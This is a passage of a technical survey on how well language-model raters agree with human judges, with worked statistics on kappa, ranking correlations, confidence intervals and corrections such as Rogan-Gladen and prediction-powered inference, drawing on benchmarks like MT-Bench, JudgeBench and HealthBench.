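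For the noisy rater, the multiplier is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, so the true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 4. The lenient rater from the start of this section, with a multiplier of 0.275, would shrink the gap to less than 3 points. Labelled outputs can also be used to correct the measured pass rates statistically.

Collot and colleagues conclude that teams comparing systems should choose the rater with the largest multiplier, or equivalently the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In one of their cases from Meta, two raters looked for safety violations in a test set where 8.3% of outputs were violations. The first caught 76% of violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other outputs, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second rater had higher accuracy (0.90 versus 0.85) and higher kappa when calculated from the published counts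 (0.42 versus 0.38), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 versus 0.75).

The first rater's larger measured gap gives it little advantage, because it also flags more outputs and its measured violation rate varies more from sample to sample. On these counts, the two effects nearly cancel, and either rater would need about the same number of outputs to detect a small difference between systems. Phi reflects this, at 0.43 for the first rater and 0.42 for the second.

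*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a rater with the same error rates for every system will rank the systems correctly on pass-or-fail scores, given unlimited data and a rater that does better than chance. It also proves that this guarantee disappears with three or more score levels. Suppose a rater scores every true 1 and every true 3 correctly but gives a 1 to nine out of ten outputs that deserve a 2. A system whose outputs all deserve a 2 gets an average of 1.1. Another system, with 60% ones and 40% threes, gets its true average of 1.8, so the rater wrongly ranks it first, even though the rater's error rates are the same for both systems.

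Han and Kim measured both kinds of agreement on the same comparisons. They ranked nine chatbots once from the human votes and once from each model rater's verdicts, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of the 36 chatbot pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

| Model rater | Kappa on single comparisons | Tau between rankings | Pairs in the opposite order |
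|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted a low median kappa and a median tau above 0.8. Kappa was low as expected, but the median tau was only 0.67. Flash-Lite and Haiku disagreed with many individual votes but still ranked systems almost as people did. This is partly because each comparison had only one user's vote. An unusual vote lowers every rater's kappa, but such votes largely cancel out in a ranking.

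The other three raters show that this doesn't always happen. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both placed the older Claude Opus 4 fourth, while people placed it seventh. Larger samples helped little. For 8 of the 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference, samples of up to 100 verdicts from Opus 5.5 did not reliably favour the same chatbot as people did. The study is limited because nine chatbots give only a coarse ranking and Luna ran with its reasoning turned off. The votes also measure what users of the website liked, which may differ from what was correct.

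A high tau can also come from an easy set of systems. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) point out in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that adding systems of very different quality raises the correlation even if the rater cannot separate the best ones. For instance, a rater that ranks ten systems correctly except for swapping the top two has a tau of 0.96, but it is useless to a developer choosing between those two. Checking a rater on individual outputs without regard to which system wrote them also misses such problems, so Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue in *JuStRank* for testing raters on the ranking itself.

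### Confidence intervals and rubrics

Analysts usually calculate confidence intervals for these measures with the bootstrap. The analyst draws 100 outputs at random from the 100 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst recalculates kappa, repeats the process a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the lenient rater, the interval around the kappa of 0.35 runs from about 0.1 to 0.6. The specificity of 0.30 is based on only 20 bad outputs, and its interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.52.

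Resampling single criteria from a rubric can understate the margin of error, because it treats verdicts on the same output as independent. A model rater that misreads an answer may get several of its criteria wrong at once, so five verdicts on one answer contain less information than verdicts on five separate answers. If 100 outputs have five criteria each and the rater's accuracy is 0.84, treating the 500 verdicts as independent gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. If errors on the same output have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is 5.6 points. If they always occur together, it is 7.2 points, the same as for 100 single verdicts.

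Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend resampling whole outputs and keeping each output's criteria together. Similarly, when several outputs answer the same prompt, they may share a source of error, so the analyst should resample prompts.

Pooling the criteria can also distort kappa. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs meet the first criterion and 10 meet the second. A rater that always marks the first as met and the second as unmet gives every output the same verdicts, so its kappa is 0 on each criterion. Over the 200 pooled verdicts, however, it agrees with people 90% of the time and its kappa is 0.80, only because its verdicts match how often each criterion is usually met. Calculating kappa separately for each criterion avoids this distortion.

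## How closely model raters match people, by task

The best-known figure for agreement between model raters and people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Six chatbots answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, choosing a winner or calling a tie. GPT-4 rated each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order.

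The 80% figure leaves out ties. For the first part of each question, the results were:

| | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | 66% | 85% |
| People with each other | 63% | 81% |

Leaving out ties removed 484 (36%) of the 1,343 votes behind GPT-4's figure. The percentages imply that GPT-4 and people agreed on only about a third of those 484.

Leaving out ties also narrows the gap between strong and weak raters. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them. Agreement fell from 83% to 54% for GPT-3.5 and from 84% to 53% for the first version of Claude. The two weaker models gave contradictory verdicts more often when the order of the answers changed, so they produced a clear winner in fewer comparisons, and those were probably the easier ones.

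Many of the MT-Bench comparisons were easy to judge too, because the chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which wasn't trained for conversation. Even with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people only about 70% of the time when two chatbots were close in quality, and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart. A team comparing two versions of one product should expect agreement closer to 70%.

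Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4's verdicts to people who had voted differently. These people called the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the original votes may have been careless, or GPT-4's fluent explanations may have swayed people.

### Twenty-one raters on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested newer models in *Reliability without Validity*, in March and April 2026. Their 21 raters came from nine providers and produced about 541,000 verdicts in 118 runs. Some of these runs tested repeatability and position bias, and the agreement runs compared the raters with the labels of three benchmarks:

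- MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons, labelled with people's preferences.
- JudgeBench supplied 350 harder pairs, in fields such as maths and coding, with labels based on which answer is correct.
- RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer.

Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench and from 0.62 to 0.90 on RewardBench. This selection shows how much the order of the raters changed, with each rater's rank in brackets:

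| Model rater | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |

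Llama falls 15 places, the most of any rater, but its fifth place on MT-Bench is uncertain. The study gives no confidence intervals, but with 2,391 items, a kappa on MT-Bench has a margin of error of roughly 0.03, and 13 other raters are within 0.03 of Llama's score. Its low score on JudgeBench is clearer, even though the margin there is about 0.10 with only 350 items. A team that chose Llama for its MT-Bench rank would have got one of the weakest raters for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

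These scores probably understate what some of the models can do. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, but the researchers turned this off or minimized it where they could, to keep the raters comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. They caution that the results may not hold with reasoning turned on. Limiting reasoning probably lowers scores most on JudgeBench, where a rater often has to solve the problem to know which answer is right.

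### Chance, ties and the fall from 0.85 to 0.51

In *Reliability without Validity*, the average gap between raw agreement and kappa was widest on MT-Bench. There, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same verdict as people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. The researchers attribute this fall of 34 points to the correction for chance, and put the chance rate at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. With that rate, however, kappa would be much higher:

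(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

For the correction alone to bring 0.849 down to 0.511, the chance rate would have to be 69%.

Ties probably explain much of the gap. The 84.9% leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If the chance rate is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to this raw agreement over all comparisons:

0.333 + 0.511 × 0.667 = 0.674

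Agreement would fall by about 17 points when ties count, and by another 16 when kappa corrects for chance. This split is inferred from the published figures, because the study doesn't report raw agreement with ties included.

Two other results fit the inference. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's agreement with people fell by almost the same amount, from 85% to 66%, when Zheng and colleagues counted ties. RewardBench's labels have no ties, and there the correction for chance explains nearly all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. If the chance rate is one half, Gemini's raw agreement of 0.956 gives a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898.

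The best raters in 2026 match people's preferences on MT-Bench about as well as people match each other's, so a kappa of 0.5 is not necessarily a sign of a poor rater. Much of the disagreement is over whether two answers are equally good, and people disagree about this too. In 2023, people agreed with each other 63% of the time on the first part of each question and 67% on the second. With a chance rate of one third, these figures give kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50.

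### Checkable answers and supplied references

A more capable model has little room to improve its agreement with labels when people themselves disagree on them. On JudgeBench, where the labels depend on which answer is correct, kappa rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, models released over nearly two years. On MT-Bench, where the labels are preferences and depend on who voted, kappa was 0.451 for the first two models and 0.457 for GPT-5.4.

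Tasks with checkable answers are easier to rate only if the rater checks the answers. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers in the prompt misled it. Telling GPT-4 to solve each problem before rating the answers reduced the failures to 6, although it often copied a mistake from the answers it was rating. Having GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate prompt, then giving it that solution as a reference, reduced the failures to 3.

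In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues gave all 54 raters reference answers to questions about reading passages, technical documents and company records. Raters only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference fully, partly or not at all. The three experts had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another, and Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.813, among the highest of all the models. On JudgeBench, where it had no reference answer, the same model came last with 0.271.

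The reference explains only part of that difference. The two benchmarks use different questions and scales, and Mixtral wrote some of the answers it rated in *Judge's Verdict*. The experts had also completed a pilot of 350 tasks and needed 80% accuracy to continue, which probably raised their agreement. Still, comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than working out whether the answer is true, and an older, cheaper model may do the comparison well.

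Grading against a reference answer requires someone to write a correct reference. A rater that accurately compares answers with an outdated reference will reject correct ones. A high score on this kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how the rater will do on questions that have no reference answer.

### Specific criteria

Some of the closest matches between model raters and people are in medicine, and so are some of the weaker ones. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* covers a system that answered patients' questions about their surgery. Physicians and a model rater each sorted the answers into four categories and agreed 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, model raters scored summaries of clinical records with an instrument already validated for human raters. The best rater used OpenAI's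 o3-mini and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with people (95% interval 0.77 to 0.85). Both tasks gave the rater a fixed set of explicit categories or criteria.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, also uses specific criteria, but its rater matches people less closely. Physicians wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a chatbot's answer meets each one. HealthBench reports GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians as a macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" is high only if the rater's "met" verdicts are usually right and it finds most of the criteria that physicians consider met. The lenient rater in the previous section, which missed 14 of 20 bad outputs, would have a macro-F1 of 0.67, and the stricter one would have 0.78.

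As a rater, GPT-4.1 scored a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts in OpenAI's own test. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 answers with 6,200 physician verdicts and found nearly the same score, 0.707. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure on 52 HealthBench cases, and its model raters scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against physicians. The physicians also disagreed with each other at times, scoring 0.728.

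A newer rater might close some of this gap. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) still used GPT-4.1 for HealthBench because the benchmark's creators recommend it, although the model ranked 14th of 21 on JudgeBench. But a new rater's scores would be hard to compare with old ones, and changing the rater wouldn't settle the cases on which physicians disagree.

Hisada and colleagues also show that people can agree on a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. They adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. Pairs of physicians reviewed the resulting criteria, and both physicians approved 93.6% of them unchanged. But when they judged whether a chatbot's answer met each criterion, they agreed only 75.6% of the time (kappa 0.51). For instance, two doctors may both want an answer to say when the patient should seek urgent care, but disagree about whether a vague sentence does so.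 Defining what counts as meeting each criterion would probably help more than adding criteria.

### Local and specialist knowledge

A rater can also correctly apply a criterion that is wrong for the country where it is used. HealthBench's criteria assume particular medicines, guidelines and emergency numbers. In one case about cough syrup, replacing the drug's name in the criterion with a Japanese product's name would have penalised a correct statement about the product's ingredients, because the two formulas differ. Hisada and colleagues therefore rewrote the criterion.

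They then rated the same chatbot answers with the adapted criteria and with a plain machine translation. The verdicts differed 17.7% of the time on criteria they had changed. Rating the same answers again changed 7.3% of verdicts, so noise explains less than half of the difference. The ranking of 18 chatbots hardly changed (Kendall's tau was 0.817, with about 14 of the 153 pairs switching places), so a leaderboard would barely show that many verdicts were wrong for Japanese patients.

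One of the weaker results comes from clinical work in Rwanda, where the best model rater in a 2026 *npj Digital Medicine* study matched clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria. General medical knowledge may not be enough to judge advice for a clinic with its own medicines, equipment and referral routes.

Local experts are expensive, but some projects can afford them. An earlier Rwandan study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, paid six senior doctors about $9.17 for each answer they rated, in English or Kinyarwanda. At that price, a local validation set of 500 ratings would cost about $4,600. It would show which criteria a model rater can score in place of the doctors.

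### Work on which experts disagree

Experts disagree most when the work has no single right answer. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers professional tasks such as reports, slide decks and spreadsheets from 44 occupations. An expert in the relevant occupation compares two or more pieces of work without knowing who made them, and each comparison takes over an hour on average. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) trained a model rater to imitate these choices on 220 tasks. The rater agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

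Four of these studies measure both kinds of agreement in the same way:

| Task | Measure | Model rater and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers to a reference (Han and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.81, among the best raters | 0.80 |
| Health criteria (Hisada and colleagues) | Balanced F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Agreement | 66% | 71% |
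| Chatbot answers, ties counted (Zheng and colleagues) | Agreement | 66% | 63% |

The measures differ from row to row, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In every row, the model raters come fairly close to the people.

A small gap in agreement can mean a larger gap in accuracy. Suppose that every GDPval comparison has a right answer and that experts and the model rater make independent mistakes. Two experts who agree 71% of the time would then each be right about 82% of the time, and a rater that agrees with them 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time. The rater would therefore make about 40% more mistakes than an expert (on 25% of comparisons rather than 18%), although the gap in agreement is only 5 points. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the rater a full substitute for experts, and they don't provide its verdicts for every task.

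Legal reasoning produced even less agreement. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 assess free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In four steps, the court considers whether the state interfered with free speech, whether the law allowed it, whether the state had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the model's assessments with the court's reasoning and scored how thorough each step was, from 1 to 5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the same procedure.

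The model raters matched the students 96 to 98% of the time on whether a step was present, but this was an easy test because almost every step was. On thoroughness, the model raters agreed with one another much more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the students. Each model's scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models share their own scoring pattern, and that their consistency doesn't make them a valid substitute for people.

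The students' alpha is low partly because most scores were 4 or 5, and a narrow range of scores lowers alpha, as it does kappa and the ICC. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. A reference also helped less here than in question answering, because the raters had to compare an argument with a long judgment, which can depend on practical considerations. In one case, the court accepted that checking large numbers of photocopies sent to prisoners would overburden prison staff, a point that GPT-5.4 had missed.

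The weak correlations are less damaging to the model raters than they look, because an average of three inconsistent people is itself an unreliable reference. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average from the agreement between individuals:

reliability of the students' average = (3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

If the models and the students were measuring exactly the same quality, but with this much noise, the expected correlation would be:

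√(0.41 × 0.23) = 0.31

The three observed correlations average 0.24, not far below that. This calculation is not from the study, and it is rough because alpha also falls when some raters are stricter than others. But it means the study can't show whether the models share a bias or the students' scores were too noisy to reveal a match.

There are signs of both. The models and the students ranked three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order, with an expert's step-by-step instructions first. But the students found the most serious faults in the fourth step of its reasoning under all three prompts, while the models gave the third step their lowest scores under two of them. More annotators would help settle this. With ten equally inconsistent students instead of three, the expected correlation would rise to about 0.45, so an observed value of 0.24 would be much better evidence of a real difference.

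## Estimating human scores from model ratings

Suppose a team has the lenient rater from the 100-output table score 10,000 outputs, and has people label a random 100 of them. The rater passes 92% of the 10,000, and the usual 95% confidence interval is half a percentage point either way, but people would pass about 80%. Rating more outputs would narrow the interval without moving it toward 80%, because the interval accounts for sampling error but not for the rater's bias.

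The 100 human labels show how the rater errs, so the team can use them to correct the average. This doesn't correct individual verdicts, so the team still won't know which of the passed outputs are bad.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a solution in 1978. A rater's passes consist of good outputs that it passes correctly and bad outputs that it passes by mistake:

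observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the lenient rater, with a sensitivity of 0.975 and a specificity of 0.30, the result is:

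(0.92 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.975 + 0.30 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.275 = 0.80

The denominator is the multiplier that Collot and colleagues use to choose raters. When it is small, it magnifies any error in the other numbers. The specificity of 0.30 comes from only 20 bad outputs, six of which the rater marked as failing. If it had marked four, the specificity would be 0.20 and the corrected rate about 0.69. If it had marked eight, the specificity would be 0.40 and the corrected rate about 0.85. A sample of 20 is too small to rule out either result.

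Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, it uses this variance:

variance = (A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

- A = observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of outputs the model rated
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of bad outputs in the labelled sample
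- C = true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of good outputs in the labelled sample

In the example, B makes up two thirds of the sum and A only about 1%, so rating another 10,000 outputs would hardly help. The margin of error is about 18 points. The 100 human labels alone give 80% with a margin of 8 points, so the team would do better to ignore the model rater than to use it with this correction.

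Lee and colleagues give a formula for when the correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and model ratings are unlimited, both must be at least 85% when half the outputs are good. The same formula gives minimums of 89% when 80% of outputs are good and 96% when 95% are. None of the seven raters they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

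Their paper also gives an example where about 200 labels bring the width of the interval below 0.1, but this case is unusually easy. The observed rate is 0.30 and the specificity is 0.70, so the corrected rate is zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. With the same rater and an observed rate of 0.70, the corrected rate is 0.67, and reaching the same width takes about 540 labels, split evenly between good and bad outputs. Estimating the rate from human labels alone would take about 340.

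### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the same data differently. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for any setting with many cheap predictions and a few trusted labels. It takes three steps:

1. Average the model rater's scores over the large set, which gives 0.92.
2. For each labelled output, subtract the model's score from the human's, and average the differences. People passed two outputs that the model failed and failed 14 that it passed, so the average is (2 − 14) / 100 = −0.12.
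3. Add the two numbers: 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80.

The same steps work for scores from 1 to 5. PPI and the Rogan-Gladen correction agree here only because the rater passed 92% of outputs in both the large set and the labelled sample. If it had passed 90% of the large set, PPI would give 0.78 and Rogan-Gladen 0.73. Writing both as one formula shows why:

estimate = human average in sample + weight × (model average in large set − model average in sample)

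PPI has a weight of 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction corresponds to a weight of 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the lenient rater, this weight is 3.6, so a chance difference of two points between the large set and the sample moves the estimate by about seven points.

A refinement called PPI++ uses the weight that minimizes the variance. With plenty of unlabelled outputs, this weight is the covariance between human and model scores divided by the variance of the model scores, or 0.044 / 0.0736 = 0.60 for the lenient rater. The next table gives margins of error in percentage points for 100 random labels and unlimited model ratings. It covers the lenient rater and the stricter one, which has sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.80.

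| Method | Lenient rater | Stricter rater |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±7.8 | ±7.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±17.7 | ±11.0 |
| PPI | ±7.5 | ±7.7 |
| PPI++ | ±7.2 | ±6.4 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. It also proves that, for pass-or-fail scores, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any estimator can be under the paper's assumptions.

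One of those assumptions is that the labelled sample was drawn at random from the outputs the team wants to measure. Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the sample has a different share of good outputs from the large set. Suppose the team had labelled 50 good and 50 bad outputs from an earlier test. The lenient rater would pass about 84% of them and people 50%, so PPI would subtract 0.34 from the rater's pass rate of 0.92 on the large set. Its estimate would be 0.58, far below the true 0.80. Rogan-Gladen would still give 0.80 on average, because it uses separate error rates for good and bad outputs. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

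This advantage holds only if the rater's error rates are the same in both sets. If the 50 bad outputs were blatant failures, the rater would catch a larger share of them than of bad outputs in ordinary use, and the estimated specificity would be too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, a 2026 paper on constrained maximum likelihood, includes the rater's true- and false-positive rates in the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs.

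### How many human labels are needed

The value of a model rater under PPI++ depends on r, the correlation between its scores and the human ones. With ample unlabelled data, n human labels are worth about this many:

effective number of labels = n / (1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.7 therefore has roughly the same effect as doubling the number of human labels, since 1 / (1 − 0.49) = 1.96. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the correlation equals the phi coefficient, as Rao and Callison-Burch showed, so a team can calculate it from the confusion matrix. The table below applies the formula to a system whose true pass rate is 80%. The second row shows the lenient rater, and the third shows the stricter one.

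| Correlation r | Worth of one label | Labels for a margin of ±5 points | Labels for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model rater | 1.0 | 250 | 1,540 |
| 0.41 | 1.2 | 210 | 1,280 |
| 0.58 | 1.5 | 160 | 1,020 |
| 0.70 | 2.0 | 130 | 780 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 50 | 290 |

These label counts are for one system. Measuring two systems separately to within ±5 points gives a margin of about ±7 points on the difference between them. The gain from using model ratings shrinks when unlabelled outputs are scarce. With r = 0.7 and ten unlabelled outputs per labelled one, each label is as informative as 1.8 labels used without model ratings. With one unlabelled output per labelled one, that figure falls to 1.3.

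*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) derives rules of thumb from simulations. A model rater is worth using when r² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The lenient rater, with an r² of 0.16, is too poor to use, and the stricter one, at 0.34, falls between the two thresholds. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. This is only a minimum, and 15 labels still leave a wide margin of error with any rater in the table.

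High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If people pass 90% of outputs and a rater passes 90% at random, they agree 82% of the time and the rater's average is exactly right. But the correlation is zero, so the ratings can't replace any human labels. The team can only find out that the average is right by having people label outputs.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that human labels can never be worth more than twice their number under certain conditions:

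- Both people and the model rater give pass-or-fail scores.
- People label a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased and uses nothing except the scores.
- The rater agrees with people at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the system's true pass rate.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and the rater agrees with people 90% of the time. Bad outputs are then as common as the rater's mistakes. Even if the rater fails all ten bad outputs in every 100, it also fails ten good ones, so half of its failures are wrong. The correlation between its ratings and human ratings is 0.67, and each human label combined with the model ratings gives as much information as 1.8 human labels alone.

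The theorem is aimed at the newest models, which may well be better at a task than the model that rates them. But its last condition compares only two percentages, so it can also apply to an ordinary product. If 97% of a product's outputs are good, the limit applies to any rater that agrees with people 97% of the time or less, however capable the rater is.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the best possible gain stayed below two except when leading models rated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the rater, the gain sometimes came close to two but never exceeded it. Letting the rater give a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues prove that PPI has a similar limit in that case.

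The limit rises when rating is easier than doing the task, as it can be when the rater has a reference answer. If the rater makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit for PPI is a factor of four. The theorem also does not apply when outputs are sampled separately from different groups, but in the experiments, adding a rater to this kind of sampling rarely gained more than a factor of two.

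### Comparing two systems

Labelling outputs from every system is expensive, so a team may want to measure a rater's error rates once and reuse them. This can go badly wrong. In the earlier invented example, people passed 80% of system A's outputs and 70% of B's, while a biased rater passed 78% and 84.5%. Its sensitivity was 0.95 for both systems, but its specificity was 0.90 for A and 0.40 for B. If the team labels only A's outputs and applies A's error rates to both systems, the corrected pass rates are:

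A: (0.78 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.80

B: (0.845 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.88

A is the better system, but the correction increases B's lead from 6.5 points to 7.6. Correcting both systems with the same error rates can never reverse a wrong ranking, because it always divides the raw gap by the same factor. With B's own specificity, the formula gives B its true rate of 0.70.

Fiedler found this failure in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large rated the answers, and the benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The estimates of that difference, in percentage points, were:

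| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The rater's multiplier was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction gave a gap of about −33, which is the raw gap of −12.7 divided by 0.38. Using separate error rates for each model removed this confident but wrong result, but made the interval too wide to use. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value. The labelled questions may have favoured Gemma by chance, since a second rater led to almost the same overestimate.

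Error rates are unequal partly because a rater can't reward knowledge it lacks. Suppose a rater marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. A system then loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question the rater gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that if several systems are right wherever the rater is right, such a rater ranks them in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

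Fiedler recommends calculating the multiplier separately for each system, with a confidence interval for the difference. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing error rates, but sharing may still be unsafe if the interval includes zero. On maths questions, the interval for Mistral Large ran from −0.25 to +0.02. Gemma and Qwen were 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

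### Fourteen lenient raters

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several raters could make up for one another's leniency. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and each model then rated the feedback from all 14 as valid or invalid. Human labels already existed for one model's feedback, and experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five more.

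Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most raters recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also rejected the most valid feedback (16.2%).

The goal was to estimate the share of valid feedback for each model. The worst estimate from any single rater was off by 17.6 points. Jain and colleagues compared three ways of combining the raters:

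| Method | How it works | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Feedback is valid if at least 8 of 14 raters accept it | 14.8 points |
| Minority veto | Feedback is invalid if at least 4 raters reject it | 2.8 points |
| Regression | Estimates each rater's error rates with human labels for five models | 1.2 points |

The regression extends the Rogan-Gladen idea to many raters. It takes 196 pass rates, one for each pair of rater and feedback writer, and looks for the 14 shares of valid feedback, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities that best reproduce those rates, with a penalty for departing from the human labels. Its maximum error was 15.8 points without human labels, and it matched the best vote when given labels for one model.

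These errors exaggerate the differences between the methods. The majority vote did badly mainly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and each missing verdict counted against the feedback. After the researchers repaired most of these, the majority vote's maximum error fell to 4.8 points. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the team's own summary, leaves out this figure and compares the veto with the 14.8 from before the repair. The veto's threshold of four also came from the same six labelled models used to measure its error, so it may do worse on new models.

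The regression had a stricter test, on models whose labels it had not used. But calibrating on five labelled models left only one for each test, so 1.2 points is the average of six individual errors, not the largest. The labelled models were also very similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4% valid. Predicting each model's share from the average of the other five, without a rater, would give an average error of 2.3 points. The regression improves on that, but the study can't show how well it would work for a model of very different quality.

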